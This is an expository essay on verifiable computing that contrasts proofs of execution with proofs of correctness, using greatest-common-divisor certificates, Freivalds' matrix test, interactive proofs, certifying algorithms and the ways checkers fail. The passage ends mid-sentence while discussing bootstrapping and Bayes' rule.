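# Proving that a computation was run and proving that its answer is right

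## Two different things a proof about an output can establish

Verifiable computing is the branch of computer science that deals with checking results from other people's computers. A company without the machines for a large calculation rents them and gets an answer back. The answer may be wrong because a disk corrupted the data, someone misconfigured the software, or the operator made it up to save money. Repeating the whole calculation would expose such faults but defeat the purpose of renting. Researchers have therefore developed proofs that accompany the answer and take much less work to check than the calculation took to run.

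A proof about an output can establish either that a particular program, given a particular input, produces that output, or that the output is a right answer to the question. If the program has a mistake in it, a proof of the first kind can be valid even though the answer is wrong. A proof of the second kind can show that an answer is right even when somebody reached it by a different method from the one they promised to use.

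### The two claims as formulas

A program is a fixed list of instructions that turns an input into an output. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, one can write P(x) for the output of program P on input x. The execution claim about an output y is then

y = P(x).

Stating this claim requires only the text of the program, the input and the output. The claim doesn't depend on whether the program is any good.

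The correctness claim needs something further, a standard that fixes which outputs are right for which inputs. Write it as a relation,

R(x, y),

which holds when y is a right answer for x, and which does not mention P. A written statement of the relation is a specification. For the greatest common divisor, the input x is a pair of positive whole numbers (a, b), and R(x, y) says that y divides both a and b and that no larger whole number does. This tells nobody how to find y. A schoolchild who lists all the divisors of both numbers and a computer that uses a faster method have to meet the same specification.

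A relation is more flexible than a single answer key because it allows for questions with several right answers or none. "Name a prime factor of x" has two right answers for 12 and none for 1. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) start with a ground-truth function that assigns each input exactly one right output, then extend the definition to relations. They also allow approximate answers. For example, a user who wants to count the primes up to some number below a billion, and can accept a small error, may include that tolerance in the standard. In every version, someone has to define what counts as correct before an answer can be proved correct.

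### Prover and verifier

The prover supplies an answer and evidence for it, and the verifier accepts or rejects the answer. Either may be a person, but in the theory both are usually programs, and the verifier does not trust the prover. The evidence may be a certificate, which is extra data that the verifier checks alone, or it may come from an interactive proof, in which the verifier questions the prover before deciding. The questions are usually random so that the prover cannot prepare for them.

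Two properties make such a procedure worth having. Completeness means that an honest prover can get every true claim accepted. Soundness means that no prover, however clever or dishonest, can get a false claim accepted except with some small probability. In the version that Amit and colleagues use, for a verifier V,

- if the claim is true, some honest prover makes V accept with probability 1;
- if the claim is false, then for every prover, V accepts with probability at most s.

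The number s is the soundness error. It bounds the chance of being fooled on each input separately, whatever the prover's past record.

*Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, describes a small interactive proof that illustrates both properties. Take two networks, each a set of dots with lines between some of them. The prover claims that the networks differ, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. Checking this directly may mean trying every way of matching the dots, and ten dots can be matched in 3,628,800 ways. Instead, the verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which network was chosen. If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same network under different labels, the shuffled copy gives no information about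 which one was chosen, so the prover can only guess. One round has a soundness error of 1/2, and k independent rounds reduce it to 1/2^k, which is less than one in a million for twenty rounds.

The verifier in this example does far less work than the prover. This matters because, as Amit and colleagues point out, a verifier with the prover's resources could do the computation itself. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. That assumption is reasonable for a short program, but a tired person may make mistakes.

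Completeness and soundness are always relative to a claim. In the 1980s, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff framed interactive proofs around yes-or-no questions about whether a string belongs to a set. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) notes that the definition extends straightforwardly to claims of the form f(x) = y, for a function f. A proof of such a claim is a proof of correctness if f is the function that gives the greatest common divisor, and a proof of execution if f is whatever some program happens to compute. Completeness and soundness are defined the same way in both cases, so a very small soundness error doesn't indicate which claim a proof supports.

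### A faulty program

Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated division. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller by the remainder, and continues this way until the remainder is 0. The last divisor is the answer. The method works because each step leaves the set of common divisors unchanged. Any number that divides both the larger and the smaller number also divides the remainder, and any number that divides both the smaller number and the remainder also divides the larger. For 46 and 39, the remainders are 7, 4, 3, 1 and 0, so the greatest common divisor is 1.

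Now suppose that a programmer gets the stopping rule wrong. The program P does the divisions correctly but returns the first remainder below 10. On (24, 18) the first remainder is 6, so P returns 6, which is the greatest common divisor. On (46, 39) the first remainder is 7, so P returns 7, which divides neither number, since both leave a remainder of 4.

One verifier could check that P was executed, and another could check the answer against the specification. We ignore the small probability of error. If an honest prover runs P, the first verifier accepts both outputs, 6 and 7, because P produced them. The second verifier accepts 6 and rejects 7.

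| Input | Output offered | Execution claim, y = P(x) | Correctness claim, R(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (24, 18) | 6 | true | true |
| (46, 39) | 7 | true | false |
| (46, 39) | 1 | false | true |
| (24, 18) | 3 | false | false |

The first verifier accepted the 7 because the claim it was testing is true, and completeness requires it to accept true claims. Accepting the 7 was therefore not a weakness in the proof of execution, and stronger cryptography or more rounds of questions would not change the result.

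The output 1 for (46, 39) is right, but the prover did not run P as agreed. It used a working version of Euclid's algorithm or tried the possible divisors by hand. This is enough for a customer who wants the greatest common divisor, but it misleads one who needs to know what P does, perhaps because they are investigating its fault. The first verifier correctly rejects the output.

The phrase "proof of execution" can be misleading, because the equation y = P(x) describes what program P returns on input x, not how a particular machine produced y. A prover who listed divisors instead of running P would also return 6 for (24, 18), and 6 = P(24, 18) would still be true. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015) describes the problem using a transcript, a record of every intermediate value between input and output. A valid transcript exists exactly when y =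 P(x), and the prover has to persuade the verifier that one exists without the verifier reading all of it.

### From execution to correctness

An execution claim does lead to a correctness claim when someone has separately proved that the program is right on every input. The argument is a substitution:

1. For every x, R(x, P(x)). This is a fact about the program, and someone has to prove it only once.
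2. y = P(x). This is a fact about one output, and the prover supplies the evidence each time.
3. Therefore R(x, y).

A mathematician can prove that E, a correct version of Euclid's algorithm, always returns the greatest common divisor, because each step preserves the common divisors and the remainders shrink until the process ends. A verifier who then accepts a proof that 1 = E(46, 39) can conclude that 1 is the greatest common divisor of 46 and 39 without dividing anything. This argument fails at its first step for the faulty program, which does not always return the greatest common divisor, as the pair (46, 39) shows.

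The soundness error also carries over. If y is a wrong answer, R(x, y) is false. Then y cannot equal P(x), because R(x, P(x)) holds for every x. The execution claim is therefore false, and the verifier accepts it with probability at most s. This is true however the verifier checks execution, but both proofs must be about the same program. A proof about the source code doesn't help if the verifier checks a faulty translation of that code. And if the proof that R(x, P(x)) holds covers only inputs below some size, the conclusion holds only for those inputs.

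Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, describe program verification and verifiable computation as complementary problems. Program verification compares a program with a higher-level specification to check whether the program expresses what its author meant. Verifiable computation takes the program as given and checks whether the prover's execution agrees with it. Using both is attractive when one program will run many times, because the laborious work of verifying the program is done once and each later answer needs only a proof of execution.

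Inferring y = P(x) from R(x, y) requires more than the reverse. The program must be right on every input, and the question must also have only one right answer. Two numbers have only one greatest common divisor, but a number can have several prime factors. If the question asks for a prime factor of 12, a correct program might return 2 while the prover gives 3.

### What "correct" means in verifiable computing

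Writers on verifiable computing often call an output correct when they mean that the program the verifier named computes it. Walfish and Blumberg state the claim to be proved as "this program, when executed on this input, produces that output". They write that if y = p(x), where p is the program and x is the input, the prover should be able to convince the verifier that y is correct, and they call y incorrect when it differs from p(x). By this usage, if p is the faulty program, 7 is the correct output for (46, 39) and 1 is an incorrect one.

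Woodcock and colleagues state the limits more explicitly. They write of the computation f, "We are not verifying f against a specification", and add that the protocol does less work than checking the result would take. Yet they too describe the remaining risk as accepting a wrong answer as correct, where "wrong" again means different from f(x).

This is a reasonable convention among specialists. The verifier chose the program, so the program serves as the standard, and specialists are guarding against a dishonest or broken machine rather than a careless programmer. The convention causes trouble when readers take the word in its everyday sense. Chainlink's *Verifiable Inference in Artificial Intelligence*, a vendor's introduction to proofs about AI models, defines its subject as guaranteeing that a model "executed correctly" and in the next sentence says that this ensures accurate outputs.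 That conclusion would need the first line of the argument above, a proof that the model gives right answers on every input, which a guarantee of execution does not provide.

Amit and colleagues use the same word for the other claim, that the output is right. Their verifier tests an output against the ground truth, so running the model faithfully does not help if its answer is wrong. Gozon and Tian write the claim as f(x) = f*(x), where f is the trained model and f* is the ground truth, or "nature". A reader can usually tell which claim "proof of correctness" refers to by checking whether the right-hand side of the equation is a program that somebody wrote or a standard independent of that program.

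### Greatest common divisors and long-range weather

The usefulness of a correctness claim depends on whether anyone can test it. A claim about a greatest common divisor is among the easiest to test. Its specification fits in a sentence, and a prover can send two extra whole numbers that let the verifier confirm the answer with a few multiplications and divisions. A forecast issued today of the temperature at noon in Oslo six weeks from now also has a standard of correctness independent of the program that produced it, which is the actual temperature at that time. But nobody has that number yet, and no exchange between a prover and a verifier can produce it, however capable they are. The execution claim, by contrast, could be proved today. Walfish and Blumberg count scientific simulations among the computations their methods suit in principle, so a forecaster could in principle prove that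 a named weather model, run on a named set of observations, gives exactly the published figure. That proof would remain valid even if the day turned out ten degrees colder than forecast.

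## How to check a greatest common divisor, and other answers that carry a certificate

The two extra numbers that certify a greatest common divisor come from Bézout's identity, the theorem that the greatest common divisor of any positive whole numbers a and b equals some multiple of a plus some multiple of b, where the multiples may be negative. For example, the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. Anyone who has the coefficients 1 and −1 can confirm the answer without running Euclid's algorithm or trusting the person who ran it.

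### The check and why it works

The verifier knows a and b. The prover sends a claimed greatest common divisor y, together with two integers z and w. The verifier accepts if

1. y is positive,
2. y divides both a and b, and
3. za + wb = y.

The second condition makes y a common divisor, so it remains to show that no common divisor is larger. Let d be any positive common divisor, and write a = d × a′ and b = d × b′. Then

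y = za + wb = d(za′ + wb′),

so d divides y. A positive number has no divisor larger than itself, so d is at most y. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, a survey of algorithms that supply evidence with their answers, prove the same lemma in a few lines. The check uses no randomness and its soundness error is 0. It doesn't matter how the prover found z and w, or whether the prover is honest.

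For the input (212, 159), the claim might be y = 53 with the coefficients 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 212 = 4 × 53, 159 = 3 × 53 and 212 − 159 = 53, then accepts. Other coefficients also work, such as 4 and −5, because 4 × 212 − 5 × 159 = 53.

Now suppose the prover claims 51, a false answer that Amit and colleagues use as an example. Dividing 212 by 51 leaves a remainder of 8, and dividing 159 by 51 leaves a remainder of 6, so the verifier rejects the claim whatever coefficients come with it.

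The claim y = 1 is harder to dismiss, because 1 does divide both numbers. But any combination of them has the form

212z + 159w = 53(4z + 3w),

which is a multiple of 53. No choice of z and w gives 1, so no prover can satisfy the third condition. A verifier who tested only for divisibility would have accepted 1, along with any other common divisor that happened to be too small. As *A Natural GCD Algorithm* points out, it is easy to test that a program returns some common divisor, and the coefficients are what show that it is the greatest.

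The verifier must still check divisibility. The faulty version of Euclid's algorithm described earlier returns 7 for (46, 39), and a prover could pass the third condition by sending the coefficients 1 and −1, since 46 − 39 = 7. The verifier rejects the 7 because it divides neither number.

A verifier may also reject a right answer. If the prover sends the correct answer, y = 53, but miscopies a coefficient, the sum will not equal 53 and the verifier will have no grounds for accepting. Completeness guarantees only that valid coefficients exist and an honest prover can find them.

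### Finding the coefficients

The extended Euclidean algorithm finds z and w by doing the usual divisions and keeping track of how each remainder is built from a and b. For (46, 39) the steps are:

| Division | Remainder as a combination of 46 and 39 |
|---|---|
| 46 = 1 × 39 + 7 | 7 = 1 × 46 − 1 × 39 |
| 39 = 5 × 7 + 4 | 4 = −5 × 46 + 6 × 39 |
| 7 = 1 × 4 + 3 | 3 = 6 × 46 − 7 × 39 |
| 4 = 1 × 3 + 1 | 1 = −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 |
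| 3 = 3 × 1 + 0 | finished |

Each entry on the right comes from substituting the entries above it. In the second row, for example, 4 = 39 − 5 × 7, and replacing 7 by 46 − 39 gives 4 = −5 × 46 + 6 × 39. The last remainder before 0 is 1, so the prover sends y = 1 with z = −11 and w = 13. The verifier computes −506 + 507 = 1, which completes the check.

This procedure also proves Bézout's identity, because it produces suitable coefficients for every pair of positive whole numbers. The verifier doesn't need to know that. McConnell and colleagues stress that a user has to understand only why a certificate proves the given answer, not why every right answer has a certificate or how the prover found this one.

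### What the check costs

Amit and colleagues count the verifier's work as two multiplications, one addition and two divisions with remainder. Euclid's algorithm needed five divisions for (46, 39), so the check saves no work on numbers this small. The number of divisions in Euclid's algorithm can grow in proportion to the number of digits, while the verifier always performs the same five operations. But counting operations overstates the check's advantage, because most of Euclid's divisions have small quotients and are quick, whereas the verifier multiplies full-length numbers. With school methods of long multiplication and long division, the time for both Euclid's algorithm and the check grows roughly as the square of the number of digits.

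Faster methods exist for both jobs. Möller's *On Schönhage's Algorithm and Subquadratic Integer GCD Computation* describes a way to compute greatest common divisors in time that grows more slowly than the square of the number of digits. For the best such methods, the ratio of their running time to that of a single multiplication grows only as the logarithm of the number of digits.

Dumas and Kaltofen (2018), in *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra*, argue that checking a cloud service's results makes economic sense only if it takes fewer resources than the calculation. Checking a greatest common divisor meets that standard, but the saving is modest.

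Checking the answer is useful mainly because the check doesn't depend on the program that produced it. Running a program twice can reveal a passing hardware fault, but a programming mistake or a permanent fault in the chip will produce the same wrong answer both times. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, traces wrong quotients from Intel's Pentium chip to five entries missing from its division table, and estimates one error in every 40 billion single-precision divisions of random numbers. Repeating one of those divisions on the same chip would have given the same wrong quotient, but multiplying the quotient by the divisor and comparing the product with the original number would have exposed the error. Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, propose building checks into hardware and software to guard against such arithmetic errors.

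A check that doesn't depend on the program also catches wrong answers caused by anything the program runs on, including the operating system and the processor. The same check works for any program that solves the problem, so it doesn't need to change when the supplier installs a new version. Mehlhorn adds in the lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms* that a supplier could keep the program secret and publish only the checker.

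### Checking a program that supplies no certificate

Many existing programs return an answer without a certificate. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) develops a theory of checkers for such programs. The checker can run the program again on other inputs and test whether the answers are consistent.

Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's definition. A checker for a problem receives a program P, an input x and a whole number k that sets the level of confidence. It must work for every program P that always halts:

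- if P is right on every input, the checker answers "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k;
- if P is wrong on x, the checker answers "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

The definition allows the checker to give either answer if P is right on x but wrong on some other input. A verdict of "buggy" therefore indicates a fault somewhere in the program, but the output on x may still be right.

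Any problem that a computer can solve has a trivial checker, which runs a correct program and compares its answer with that of P, the program being checked. But a user who had a program known to be correct would not need P to solve the problem. Kompella and Adleman rule out such checkers by requiring that the checker's own running time, not counting the time P spends on its answers, grow more slowly than the time needed to solve the problem.

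Modular exponentiation, the calculation at the centre of the RSA encryption system, can be checked using the rule a^b × a^f = a^(b+f). The calculation raises a to the power b and keeps only the remainder after division by m. Suppose that the program being checked, P, returns 4 as the remainder when 3^5 is divided by 7, when the true remainder is 5. The checker picks another exponent at random, say 2, and runs P on 3^2 and 3^7. If P answers these correctly, with 2 and 3, the checker multiplies 4 by 2 and reduces the result, 8, to 1. This doesn't match the 3 that P returned for 3^7, so the checker reports a bug.

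That comparison isn't enough by itself, because a program can be consistently wrong. One that always answers 1 would pass every time, since 1 × 1 = 1. Kompella and Adleman therefore have the checker first gather evidence that P is right for most exponents. It starts with squares, which it can compute directly, and works up to larger powers by using P's answers on smaller ones. If P is right for most exponents, a randomly chosen one will expose a wrong answer at least half the time, and repeating the comparison with new random exponents raises the chance of catching it.

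The usual way of raising a number to the power b takes a number of multiplications proportional to log b, the number of binary digits in the exponent. In the common cases, including RSA, the checker's own multiplications grow only as log log b. For an exponent of 2,048 binary digits, that means 11 multiplications instead of 2,048, before constant factors. But each question to P requires a full run of P, so checking a program this way can take longer than the original work, as Dumas and Kaltofen observe.

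### Algorithms that produce their own certificates

Someone writing a new program can avoid those extra runs by having it output a certificate. McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm "certifying" if it does this with every answer, and the extended Euclidean algorithm is an old example.

Another example is deciding whether each dot in a network of dots and lines can be coloured red or green so that every line joins two different colours. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, so the user cannot tell from its output whether the answer is right. A certifying program also supplies a certificate, which takes a different form for each answer. For a yes, the certificate is a colouring, and the verifier checks that each line joins a red dot to a green one. For a no, it is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. The colours would have to alternate around the loop, so after an odd number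 of steps the starting dot would need to be both red and green.

McConnell and colleagues trace the wider use of certifying algorithms to a bug in LEDA, a popular software library. In 1991 LEDA gained a program for deciding whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The program used a method by Hopcroft and Tarjan that had been proved correct, and the developers had tried it on a small number of networks. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher, who ran the project, a network that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. They needed some days to find the mistake, which was in the code and so was not ruled out by the proof of the method.

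The drawing was itself a certificate that the network was planar. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should also justify the opposite answer. Kuratowski had proved in the early twentieth century that every non-planar network contains a stretched copy of one of two small networks: five dots all joined to one another, or two groups of three dots with every dot in one group joined to every dot in the other. When the program answers that a network is non-planar, it now points out such a copy, and the verifier follows the copy's paths and checks that they meet only at their ends. The first certifying version took time proportional to the square of the network's size, while the version without certificates took time proportional to the size itself. Mehlhorn and Näher later got the certifying version to run in time proportional to the size as well.

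These certificates are most useful when the answer is difficult to find. A matching is a set of lines in a network no two of which share a dot, like a set of pairs of colleagues in which nobody belongs to two pairs. Finding the largest possible matching takes a complicated algorithm, the first efficient version of which came from Jack Edmonds in 1965. His algorithm also produces a label for each dot, such that every line either touches a dot labelled 1 or joins two dots with the same label i, where i is at least 2. If n₁ dots have label 1 and nᵢ dots have label i, then no matching can have more lines than

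n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The lines in a matching share no dots, so at most n₁ of them can touch dots labelled 1, and at most half of nᵢ can fit among the dots labelled i. For five people seated in a ring, each able to pair up with either neighbour, the label 2 on everybody gives a limit of ⌊5/2⌋ = 2. A matching with two pairs is therefore as large as possible. It takes real mathematics to show that suitable labels always exist, and the verifier can ignore all of it.

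McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms. They also prove that any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can be made certifying, in a weak sense, without becoming much slower. They admit that this construction is artificial. Finding a natural certificate for a new problem still takes ingenuity.

### Checking a matrix product by chance

Sometimes the verifier can do without a certificate by choosing a question at random. Suppose that a prover multiplies two square tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, and claims that the product is C. Rusins Freivalds found a test that avoids multiplying A by B. The verifier picks a column v of random numbers, each 0 or 1, and checks whether

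A(Bv) = Cv.

Multiplying an n-by-n matrix by a single column takes about n² multiplications, and the test does this three times. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million multiplications against 1 billion. Faster methods of multiplying two matrices exist, but no known method needs as few as n² multiplications.

If C is right, the two sides agree for every v. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in column j of some row. The entry of Dv in that row is d × vⱼ plus terms that depend on the other entries of v. With those other entries fixed at any values, changing vⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so the total can be 0 for at most one of the two values of vⱼ. A wrong product therefore passes a trial with probability at most 1/2.

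A small example reaches that limit. The product of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover sends 51 instead of 50. If v is (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the verifier misses the error. If v is (1, 1), the left side is (41, 93) and the right side is (41, 94), so the verifier rejects. The verifier catches the error with two of the four possible columns, (0, 1) and (1, 1), and misses it with the other two.

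Twenty independent trials reduce the probability of accepting a wrong product to at most 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with a thousand rows, the trials take about 60 million multiplications, far fewer than the billion needed to compute the product by the standard method. The prover must commit to C before learning the random columns, because a prover who knew that the verifier would use only (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of C without being caught.

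In *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, Wasserman and Blum suggest that checkers in real-time systems generate and store random bits in advance, since there may be no time to generate them when an answer arrives. Stored bits work for Freivalds' test as long as whatever produces C cannot read them.

### Proving that two networks differ

For some questions, nobody knows a short certificate that works in every case, but a verifier can still check the answer by exchanging messages with the prover. A prover can show that two networks are the same apart from their labels by giving the relabelling that turns one into the other. To show that they differ in more than their labels, it can use the coin-flipping proof described earlier.

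Six dots can be joined into a single hexagon or into two separate triangles. Both networks have six lines, and every dot has two lines, so counting dots and lines doesn't distinguish them. In each round the verifier flips a coin to choose one of the networks, then sends the prover a list of its lines with the dots numbered 1 to 6 at random. The verifier rejects the claim after a single wrong reply.

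Suppose the list is 1–4, 4–6, 6–1, 2–3, 3–5, 5–2. The prover starts at 1, follows the lines, and gets back to 1 after three steps, so it replies "triangles". In a hexagon, getting back would have taken six steps.

Suppose the claim is false and both networks are hexagons under different labels. Six labels can be assigned to six dots in 720 ways, and 60 different lists of lines describe a hexagon. Each list arises from 12 of the 720 assignments, whichever hexagon the verifier started with. The list is therefore equally likely after heads and after tails, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess.

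The verifier must keep the coin flips secret. If careless software or a predictable random-number generator reveals them to the prover, the prover can pass every round even when the two networks are identical. Freivalds' test needs secrecy only until the prover has committed to C, after which the verifier can publish the random column.

### How far interactive proofs reach

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that two sets of yes-or-no questions are the same. IP is the set of questions that have an interactive proof with an efficient verifier, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE is the set of questions that a computer can settle using an amount of memory limited in the same way.

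The limit on memory is much looser than a limit on time, because a computer can reuse memory. A memory of only 300 bits has 2^300 possible states, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, and a program may pass through a large share of them before it halts. One direction of the theorem is fairly easy to see, because a computer can work out the prover's best chance of success in any interactive proof by going through every possible conversation one at a time and reusing its memory. The surprising part was the converse, that a verifier with little time can check the answer to every question that needs only a moderate amount of memory.

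For a board game on an n by n board that always ends within n² moves, deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position is a problem in PSPACE, because a computer can explore one line of play, erase it and explore the next. On a large board, this search would take longer than anyone could wait. The theorem still guarantees a procedure by which a prover who knew the answer could convince a verifier who could not feasibly find it.

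This guarantee has limited practical use because the theory allows the prover unlimited computing power, and there may be no machine powerful enough to act as the honest prover for a large board. Dumas and Kaltofen set a stricter goal, which is to keep the prover's running time close to that of the best known algorithm that produces no certificate.

The theorem also requires a precisely defined question. Each input must have a definite yes-or-no answer that some program can compute within the memory limit. "Can the first player force a win?" qualifies because the rules of the game determine the answer, but "Which move would most unsettle a nervous opponent?" doesn't qualify until someone defines what unsettling means and how to compute it. For a claim of the form R(x, y), the question is whether the relation R holds for that pair, so the theorem can't apply until someone has written down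 R. Amit and colleagues cite Shamir's theorem to show how far their framework extends.

### How checkers fail

A verifier is a program too, and it can contain mistakes. Suppose that a programmer implements the check on greatest common divisors with numbers stored in eight bits, so that the computer keeps only the remainder of each result after division by 256. Both 212 and 159 fit in eight bits. A prover now claims that their greatest common divisor is 1 and sends z = 5 and w = 3. The true sum is

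5 × 212 + 3 × 159 = 1,537 = 6 × 256 + 1,

which the computer stores as 1. Since 1 divides both numbers, the verifier accepts a false claim. The lemma about common divisors is still true, but the program doesn't test the equation that the lemma requires. Using 32 or 64 bits would only make the misleading coefficients larger, because 53 is odd and some multiple of it always leaves remainder 1 on division by a power of 2.

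A checker may also do exactly what its author wrote and still be unsound because the author left out a condition. For example, the checker must require y to be positive, because −53 also divides both 212 and 159, and −1 × 212 + 1 × 159 = −53. Amit and colleagues' rule for their verifier requires divisibility and the right sum but doesn't mention the sign. Elsewhere they take y to lie between 1 and 10,000, which would exclude −53, but an engineer who copied only the rule would build a checker that accepts it. McConnell and colleagues include the requirement that y be positive in their lemma.

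They also give a less obvious example. Suppose that a program claims to have found the cheapest route from a starting town s to every other town, and reports a cost D for each. If every road has a positive cost, it is enough to check that

- D(s) = 0;
- for every road from u to v, D(v) is at most D(u) plus the cost of the road;
- every town v other than s has some road leading to it from a town u for which D(v) equals D(u) plus the cost of the road.

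If some roads are free, these conditions no longer suffice. Let a road from s to u cost 1, and let free roads run from u to v and from v to u. The true costs of reaching u and v are both 1. A program that reports 0 for both passes every check, because the free road from each town justifies the cost reported for the other. McConnell and colleagues repair the check by having the program also number the towns. A free road then counts as a justification only if it leads from a lower number to a higher one, which rules out this circular justification.

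The verifier also needs its own copy of the inputs, a and b. If the program could overwrite both with 1, it could pass the check every time by returning 1 with the coefficients 1 and 0.

Bartsch and Goerigk (2001), in *Mechanical a-posteriori Verification of Results*, took several of these dangers into account when they built a checker for the Relais Master, an expert system used on German railways to plan electrical tests for the relay assemblies that control the trains. A plan is safe if the tests would detect every defect in the circuit, and good if it also avoids too many relay switchings, which wear the equipment. Producing a good plan takes complicated heuristics that would be very hard to prove correct. Checking that a plan is safe is far simpler, and the plan's quality doesn't affect safety. Bartsch and Goerigk therefore left the expert system unchanged and wrote a separate program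 to check its plans. The program worked on text copies of the circuit and the plan so that the expert system couldn't interfere with it.

Bartsch and Goerigk proved that whenever the checker accepts a plan for a valid circuit, the plan is safe. They used ACL2, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. The checker is much smaller than the expert system, and McConnell and colleagues expect that this will usually be so, which makes formal proofs about checkers more realistic than formal proofs about the programs they examine. The theorem allows the checker to reject a safe plan, but the engineers could accept that inconvenience. The proof applies only to assemblies made of terminals, connectors and relay contacts, because Bartsch and Goerigk left diodes, resistors and capacitors out of their description of the circuits.

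## Choosing the standard the answer is checked against

Bartsch and Goerigk had to write down what makes a plan safe before they could prove their railway checker sound. Any proof of correctness depends on a similar choice, because it shows that the input x and the answer y satisfy a relation R(x, y) that somebody picked. If R is badly chosen, a prover can satisfy the verifier with answers that nobody wants, or the proof may show only that the program produced y from x.

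### What makes a standard independent

A standard of correctness is independent of a program P if it can be stated without mentioning P and P could fail to meet it. The definition of the greatest common divisor meets both conditions, since it refers only to divisors and rules out the 7 that the faulty program returned for (46, 39).

Now suppose that the supplier of the faulty program proposes that an answer is right if it is what P returns. Then

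R(x, y) means y = P(x).

P is right on every input if R(x, P(x)) holds for every x. Putting P(x) in place of y turns this into

P(x) = P(x),

which is true of any program that gives an answer. A program that returned 5 for every pair of numbers would be flawless by its own standard. The correctness claim has become the execution claim under another name, and a proof of it tells the customer nothing that a proof of execution would not.

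Under this standard, a prover can still make a false claim, such as offering 1 for (46, 39) when P returns 7, but P itself can no longer be wrong.

The dependence can be harder to spot. The supplier might say that the right answer is the first remainder below 10 when one divides the two numbers repeatedly. This standard doesn't mention P, and checking against it could expose a typing mistake or a failing chip. But the supplier wrote it by reading P, so it has the same wrong stopping rule. A similar problem arises when a programmer saves a program's outputs and uses them as the expected answers in later tests. The tests will show when the program's behaviour changes, but tests made from P's outputs will also accept 7 as the right answer for (46, 39).

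In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), a well-known attack on the idea of proving programs correct, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis write that proving a program agrees with its specification has value only if the two are "independently derived". They doubt that real projects can manage this, because when a program fails during development, programmers either use the specification to correct the program or change the specification in response to the failure. After many such changes, agreement between the two may show only that the same people edited both.

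A standard for P may still refer to another program. A bank replacing its interest software might want the new program to match the old one to the penny, oddities included. Any difference then counts as an error in the new program. If the bank instead wants the interest to match its contracts, it needs a standard that applies to both programs.

### The second copy of the newspaper

In section 258 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) considers someone who resolves to write "S" in a diary on every day that a certain sensation occurs. Nobody else can observe the sensation, and the diarist can't define it in other words. Some days later the diarist writes "S" again. The diarist can judge whether this is the same sensation as before only by whether it seems the same. Wittgenstein concludes that there is no criterion of correctness: "whatever is going to seem right to me is right",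 and so "here we can't talk about 'right'". *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* calls this the "Diary Case" and summarizes a later remark as meaning that the notation in the diary has no function.

In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes someone who is unsure when a train leaves and checks by picturing a page of the timetable. If the picture is another memory that nobody can test, it cannot confirm the first one. Wittgenstein compares this to buying more copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. A second copy would help if the first were smudged, but a false report would appear in both. Likewise, running program P again can reveal a fault in the first run, but an error in P itself would affect both runs.

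Philosophers still disagree about what Wittgenstein's argument shows about language and sensations. A programmer is better off than the diarist because anyone can read the text of P, so there is a fact about what P returns on x, and a verifier can catch a prover who misreports it. But the comparison with the diarist does hold when the question is whether P itself is right. If "right" means only "what P returns", there is no criterion by which P could be right or wrong.

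### Certifying a gauge by reading it

Epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, offers a related argument about evidence. Jonathan Vogel published the central example in 2000, and Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets it out in detail. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to believe either that it is reliable or that it isn't. One day she reasons:

1. The gauge reads "F".
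2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the gauge matches the tank.

She does the same on many other days, whatever the gauge reads. Eventually she concludes that the gauge always matches the tank and is therefore reliable, although she has never looked into the tank.

Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The first step is justified because Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, and the second because the gauge is reliable. The third follows by logic. Reliabilism therefore seems to let her establish that the gauge is reliable by reading the gauge, which philosophers call bootstrapping. In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the same problem arises for any theory on which people can gain justified beliefs from a source before they have reason to think it reliable. He called this the problem of easy knowledge.

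An engineer could treat the faulty program in the same way. She runs P on a thousand pairs, records each output as the greatest common divisor, and notes that P agreed with the record every time. Any program would score perfectly on this test, because it is checked against its own outputs.

Bayes' rule shows how little the score is worth. It says that the odds on a hypothesis after some evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio

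(probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true) / (probability of the evidence if it is false).

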